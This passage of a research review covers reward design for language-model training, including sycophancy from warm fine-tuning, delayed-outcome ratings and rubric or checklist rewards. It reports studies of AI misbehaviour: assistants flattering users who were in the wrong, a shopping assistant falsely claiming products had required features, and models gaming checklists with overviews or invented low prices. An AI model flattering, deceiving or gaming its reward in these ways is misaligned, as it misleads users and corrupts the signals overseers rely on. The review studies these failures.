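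Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth was responsible, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* by also training models on replies whose tone had not been changed. They fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations with ChatGPT, about ten times as many as in the earlier study. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones.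 A DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute these declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests.

Both results may be right. The cold-style control used only models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used small models and far more conversations, and small models may lose abilities more easily during fine-tuning. A same-tone control on the larger models would help settle the dispute. When Shi and colleagues used training examples closer to the tests, most of the losses shrank, even with warm replies. Choosing the tone to suit each subject reduced sycophancy, but Llama still resisted the user's view in only 9.6% of test cases, up from 3.7%.

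Both studies mainly trained models to imitate rewritten replies, so they offer only weak evidence about rewards. Shi and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward centred on empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also slightly more sycophantic, less honest about its beliefs and worse at recalling facts. This fits the idea that a reward for pleasing people can damage other qualities, but it was a single run, and the researchers call it preliminary.

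### How agreeable answers affect people

Flattering advice about a personal conflict is harder for a user to check than a wrong fact, and it may change what the user does next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the community had decided that the writer did. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

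They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with an assistant that had been set either to affirm them or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the affirming assistant.

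The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The answers are stronger evidence of harm, because the affirming assistant mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. The effects were larger in the first experiment, at about two points on being in the right and one and a half on repair. The community had found the user in the wrong in those disputes, but participants were only imagining themselves in the user's place.

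*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for weeks as they repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic assistant. They consistently felt good in the moment, but the study found no sign of later benefits. They did not gain in intellectual humility or in connection to the people around them, although people typically gain in both after support from another person.

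Some of what users like about sycophantic assistants is harmless. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three facets and reports that people respond well to one, excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness. A reward based on people's reactions might therefore discourage grovelling while encouraging enthusiasm for a poor idea. The paper also links sycophancy to empathy, so reducing everything that resembles flattery could make an assistant worse at comforting people.

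### Judges that know the goal or see the outcome

If the problem in these findings is uninformed approval, giving judges more information could make them better at telling help from flattery, but knowing the user's goal may not be enough. The judges in Suh and colleagues' training knew the goal, so they could mark down a charming reply that ignored it, but they might still have missed false information in a reply that addressed it. When a financial client talked GPT-6 Astra out of its recommendation, the judge knew exactly what needs the client had expressed and gave full credit for every one.

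Information about the facts helps more, as the 72% accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment suggests. For advice, the relevant facts often lie in the future, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the judge's rating until after a simulated outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which gives the assistant a reason to exaggerate. Delaying the rating removes that incentive because the rating then depends on what the user actually got.

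The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. A customer might require a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 400 dollars when 300 would have been enough was worth 0.75. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had learned more about the purchase. A language model supplied the ratings in training, and the researchers then tested both versions with 200 people.

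| Result with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally happy with the two assistants at first, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would not have revealed that the first sometimes claimed products had the required feature when none did. The second told customers the truth, and its similar immediate rating suggests that an assistant can be honest without losing much approval. In simulation, the method also improved advice about restaurants and courses. After training on shopping alone, the second assistant did better than the first on general tests of false statements and sycophancy, though only slightly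 better on sycophancy.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate. If the simulator predicts outcomes without access to what the assistant told the customer, the assistant can't improve its score by misleading the simulator. Errors would still add noise, and a simulator that was consistently wrong about some kind of purchase would train the assistant to give bad advice about it.

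Shopping suits the method unusually well because a product either has the required feature or lacks it, and the customer soon finds out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which applies a similar idea to every kind of conversation. But someone who follows flattering advice and never apologises to a friend may stay satisfied with the assistant for months. A later rating would penalise that advice only if the user had recognised the harm it did, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more certain that they were right.

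## Whether one reward can serve both kinds of task

A reward for both kinds of task has to measure whether an answer is correct when a program can check it, and how well the answer suits the user otherwise. CollabLLM's reward added a judge's rating to a score for task success, but each of its three tasks needed its own measure of success. Since 2025, several groups have tried a more general method, in which a model writes a rubric or checklist for each request and a judge or a program scores the answer on each criterion.

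### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt x its own criteria. For an answer y, c_j(x, y) is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the list of criteria is. If the only criterion is matching a known answer, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

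Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They received a reference answer to each question and produced an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, criteria about avoiding a common mistake 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, the formula and the starting dose, and five others that bring the total weight to 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose loses 1 of the 5.3 points and scores 0.81. An answer with the right formula, dose and justification,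 but without the worked steps, the patient's data or an optional comment, scores 0.68. The weighted sum therefore ranks the answer with the wrong dose higher, even though a response missing an essential point is invalid under the instructions for writing the rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. A judge that sees the whole list can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying, though the experiments do not show whether this is why the method worked better.

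### A travel plan with a fixed budget

Suppose a couple wants a four-day plan for Lisbon that costs at most 1,200 euros. One of them uses a wheelchair, and both prefer food markets to museums. A program can add up the listed costs and count the days. A judge has to decide whether the plan suits their tastes and whether every place in it is wheelchair accessible, though the judge may not know which places are.

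The figures in the table are invented. They use the earlier formula for the best policy, with 1/b = 5, and assume that the four properties occur independently.

| Criterion | Scored by | Weight | Score if true / if false | Share of plans before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed costs total 1,200 euros or less | program | 0.4 | 1 / 0 | 30% | 76% |
| Covers four days | program | 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 95% | 97% |
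| Every place is accessible | judge | 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 40% | 47% |
| Suits the couple's tastes | judge | 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 50% | 69% |

A criterion's reward gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two scores. Accessibility has the second-largest weight but the smallest gap, 0.06, because the judge's accessibility scores are mostly guesses. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the budget to accessibility would raise the share of accessible plans only to 50% and would cut the share within budget to 66%. Better information would help far more than a larger weight. With the original weights and a reliable list of step-free places, a judge that scored accessibility perfectly would raise the share of accessible plans to 75%.

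The weights in real rubrics may also matter less than their designers expect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, rose from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on these rewards and compared it with the same model trained on a judge's plain score out of ten. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. The gain was larger on HealthBench, the open-ended test, but HealthBench also resembled the training more closely because its graders use rubrics too.

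Much of the improvement came from the reference answers. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training on a judge's marks gave a score of 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when it had only a reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with one gave 35.9%. A rubric can pass on expert knowledge to a weak judge, but somebody has to supply that knowledge, and an error in the reference answer would become a criterion in the rubric.

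Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists for ordinary requests. They took 130,000 requests from WildChat, collected answers of varying quality to each, and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model list the ways an answer could fail. The same model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. The model also wrote a program for any item that code could check exactly, such as whether the text contains a required word, and that item's score was the average of the program's result and the model's score. The researchers used the weighted totals to pick better and worse answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

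| Test | Before | Preference reward model | Same judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| IFEval (all rules followed, strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, length-corrected) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

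Training worked much better when the same judge had a checklist. Training with the preference reward model still gave better results on the two tests of general preference, but it lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench. On FollowBench, the checklist helped most with constraints on content (from 60.0 to 66.4), followed by format (60.0 to 64.0), style (87.3 to 90.7), and the user's situation (78.1 to 80.0). These differences are probably partly due to chance. Without the programs, the format score was even higher, at 68.7, although format is what programs check best.

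None of these tests measures mathematics or code. On a benchmark that measures how often a reward picks the better of two answers, the checklist reward was right 88.5% of the time in the reasoning category, and the preference reward model 98.1%. The preference model may be the better reward for tasks with correct answers, even though training with the checklist reward improved instruction following more.

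### A hybrid of judges and programs

In May 2026 Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three scores, each between 0 and 1. GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, which gives a weighted rubric score s_r. The judge also gives the whole answer an overall score s_g. Programs check explicit rules about length, required words and layout, and s_c is the share of those checks that the answer passes. The reward is

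R = ( s_r + s_c + a · s_g ) / ( 2 + a )

If a prompt has no such rules, the formula omits s_c and its denominator becomes 1 + a. The weight a falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Weng and colleagues reason that early answers differ a lot in overall quality, while later ones differ mainly in details that the rubric and the programs can detect.

Weng and colleagues also changed how they calculated advantages from rewards. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. This does little harm when answers are either right or wrong, but it magnifies trivial differences between graded scores. They instead subtracted the group mean and multiplied by 6, which gives advantages of −3, 0 and 3 for the first set of rewards and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second.

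One experiment changed only the reward and kept the requests, the model and the training budget fixed. The model was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
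| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The preference reward model improved writing almost as much as the full hybrid did, but its results on checkable rules were mixed. IFEval fell by a point, while the harder IFBench rose from 13.4 to 17.9. The full hybrid raised both scores, and IFBench reached 21.3. Adding programs to the rubric and the overall score raised IFEval by 3.5 points without making writing worse. A single reward can therefore improve both the checkable and the subjective parts of open-ended requests. In a small blind comparison of 150 pairs of answers, the majority of three human annotators preferred the model trained on the full hybrid in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

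### Reasoning scores after open-ended training

Weng and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts, of which 5,000 contained explicit instructions, 5,000 were writing requests and 3,000 described decisions with missing information. They added no maths or science problems, then tested two larger models on both kinds of task.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B before | After | GLM-4.7-Flash before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
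| IFEval | 85.4 | 87.5 | 83.5 | 89.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 30.6 | 38.5 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| Creative writing | 77.3 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| WritingBench | 74.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.4 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.8 | 62.1 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 80.7 | 81.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |

After training with a reward for open-ended work, the Qwen model improved on every open-ended test, but its score on each reasoning test changed by less than a point. The training included no maths or science problems, so the results are weak evidence about whether the same reward could teach a model to solve them.

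GLM's gain of 7.1 points on GPQA Diamond equals about 14 of the test's 198 questions, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance in an average over several runs. The AIME gain of 2.6 points equals less than one of 30 problems, so it needs no explanation.

Weng and colleagues do not explain the GPQA result, but their test settings suggest a possible cause. They limited both models' responses to about 16,000 tokens on GPQA. On AIME they allowed Qwen 32,000 and GLM 128,000, which suggests that GLM tends to reason at much greater length. Before training, GLM scored well above Qwen on AIME but 11 points below it on GPQA, as one would expect if GLM often reached the token limit on GPQA before giving an answer. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, so it may have taught GLM to finish sooner. If so, GLM gained points on questions it could already answer.

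Better presentation could have had a similar effect. GLM improved more than Qwen at following instructions, which could have made its chosen option easier for the grading program to find in each GPQA response. Practice at weighing evidence in the decision prompts might also have helped with science questions, but Qwen had the same practice and did not improve. Counting the responses without a readable answer before and after training would test the first two explanations, and rerunning GPQA with a limit of 128,000 tokens would distinguish between them.

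### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Two answers can earn the same score even if the model considered the user's situation carefully for one and hardly at all for the other. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes the Thinking Checklist Reward, which also scores the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-4o compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and lists the considerations behind the preferred answer, usually about five. A judge then scores the model's reasoning on each item from 2 to 10, where 6 means adequate.

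Good reasoning and good answers tend to occur together, so simply adding the two scores would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues therefore reward only reasoning that is better than the answer's score would predict:

reasoning score = max( 0, (average item score − 6) / 4 )

surplus = max( 0, reasoning score − m · answer score )

reward = 0.9 · answer score + 0.1 · format score + 0.05 · surplus

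Here m is a running average of the reasoning score divided by the answer score. Suppose m is 0.8, an answer scores 0.6 and its reasoning items average 9. The reasoning score is 0.75 and the surplus is 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.27, which adds 0.0135 to the reward. Raising the answer score by 0.015 would add the same amount, so the reasoning matters mainly when the answers in a group have nearly equal scores.

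Liu and colleagues trained five models of three to eight billion parameters with and without this term. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, the versions trained with it won 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points more often than they lost, though for two of the models the confidence interval included zero. Longer answers are unlikely to explain these wins, because only the reasoning grew longer during training, not the final answers.

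All the tests were open-ended and judged by language models, so they do not measure any effect on correctness. The judge could also be rewarding plans regardless of whether the answers follow them. In one of the published examples, the trained model's reasoning about problems in education is largely a plan to identify categories, give examples, consider the people affected and "ensure the answer is comprehensive". The answer did cover more, including mental health and unequal access to technology. But a model could learn to write such a plan for any question, and a judge that scored only the reasoning could not tell whether the answer followed it.

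### A learned reward on mathematics

In an experiment from October 2025, a trained reward model was a better reward for maths than a mechanical check, although the check ought to be better. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained the model to write criteria for each request, combine them with fixed criteria for that type of task, and score one answer at a time. They trained it only on pairs of better and worse answers. The model scored both answers several times. Each score for the better answer earned a reward if it was above the worse answer's average, and each score for the worse answer earned one if it was below the better answer's average.

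The researchers then used several rewards to train two assistants on about 12,000 maths problems. The table shows accuracy after 96 steps.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.0 | 89.8 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Preference reward model | 93.6 | 93.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Rule-based check | 95.0 | 90.6 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
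| PaTaRM | 95.2 | 94.3 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

With the larger assistant, PaTaRM's lead on MATH-500 is 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. Its other leads are larger. Assistants may have learned faster with PaTaRM because a learned score can still rank the answers in a group when all of them are correct, and with starting accuracies near 90% there must have been many such groups. Jian and colleagues suggest that PaTaRM helps particularly when it has to distinguish between partly correct solutions.

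However, faster improvement early in training does not guarantee a better final result. Razin and colleagues found that gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner in long training, and 96 steps is too few to show whether PaTaRM's would too. Oddly, the check also raised the larger assistant's GSM8K score by less than a point, while the ordinary preference reward model raised it by nearly four. A checker that failed to recognise some correct answers could produce this result.

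The same reward model also improved instruction following, raising Qwen3-14B from 89.0 to 90.9 on IFEval and from 86.7 to 89.2 on InFoBench. But these gains came from a separate training run on ordinary requests, so the experiments show that one reward model can serve both kinds of task, but not that one assistant improved at both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a more direct attempt. It combined verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubric rewards for open questions, and did better than either reward alone. The survey also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

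### Meeting the criteria without helping the user

Any written criterion leaves out part of its purpose, and training will teach the assistant to exploit the omission. In the travel example, the program adds up prices that the assistant itself supplied, so the easiest way to meet the budget is to list a hotel at a false price of 20 euros a night. The plan would earn full marks for cost, but the couple would be unable to book the hotel at that price.

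Similarly, in early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention every item in a checklist without completing the task. The researchers then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. They do not report how common the overviews were before or after the change.

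Bad replies can pass a program's check especially easily. In the same study, one sampled reply to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish was a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and broken English. The program that checked for Spanish gave it 100 out of 100. The judge gave it 0 when working from the checklist, but 100 when asked for a general score. Averaging a program's score with a judge's limits the error when only one of them is wrong.

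Weng and colleagues measured the opposite failure, in which a judge misses a violation of a rule that a program can check. They took 100 prompts with explicit rules, kept 16 answers to each, and scored every set ten times. Adding programs to the reward raised the share of cases in which the top-scoring answer followed all the checkable rules from 48.0% to 69.5%. It also reduced the share of comparisons in which an answer that broke more rules outscored one that broke fewer, from 14.8% to 3.1%. These scoring errors don't prove that a model had learned to exploit them, but training would reinforce them.

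Training on rubrics may have made another model, Rubicon-Preview, better at open-ended tasks but worse at following instructions. Weng and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it was trained from. Rubicon-Preview scored 8.6 points higher on Arena-Hard and 4.8 higher in creative writing, but 2.7 lower on IFEval and 2.2 lower on IFBench, which both test instruction following. Its training data and methods differed in many ways from those of Weng and colleagues, so the comparison cannot show that its rubrics caused the losses. The losses are consistent with experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, in which preference rewards made models worse at following format rules.

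The reward model can also learn to exploit the reward used to train it. Jian and colleagues first gave their reward model a fixed 1.3 points whenever it scored the better answer higher, however small the margin. Late in training, the eight-billion-parameter version collapsed, which they attribute to shortcuts that produced a tiny margin without real grounds. Giving 1.2 points for a small margin and 1.4 for a large one prevented the collapse.

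Writing better criteria is the most common remedy. Weng and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to avoid criteria that an answer could meet with keywords, templates or extra length, and to check whether each part of an answer advances the task rather than whether it is present. Training with specific criteria also seems to work better than training with general ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that a list written for each question worked better than a fixed list with items such as conciseness and correct information.

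An overall score can catch faults that no criterion mentions, such as a travel plan that meets every requirement but would exhaust the travellers. But in Weng and colleagues' reward, the weight on that score falls to zero by step 800, when the model has had the most practice at meeting the written criteria. They did not test other schedules, so it is unclear whether keeping some weight on the overall score would reduce exploitation or only add noise.

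Researchers could measure exploitation directly by withholding some of each rubric's criteria during training. If an assistant improved on the criteria it trained on but not on the withheld ones, it would have learned to meet specific criteria without learning what the user needed.
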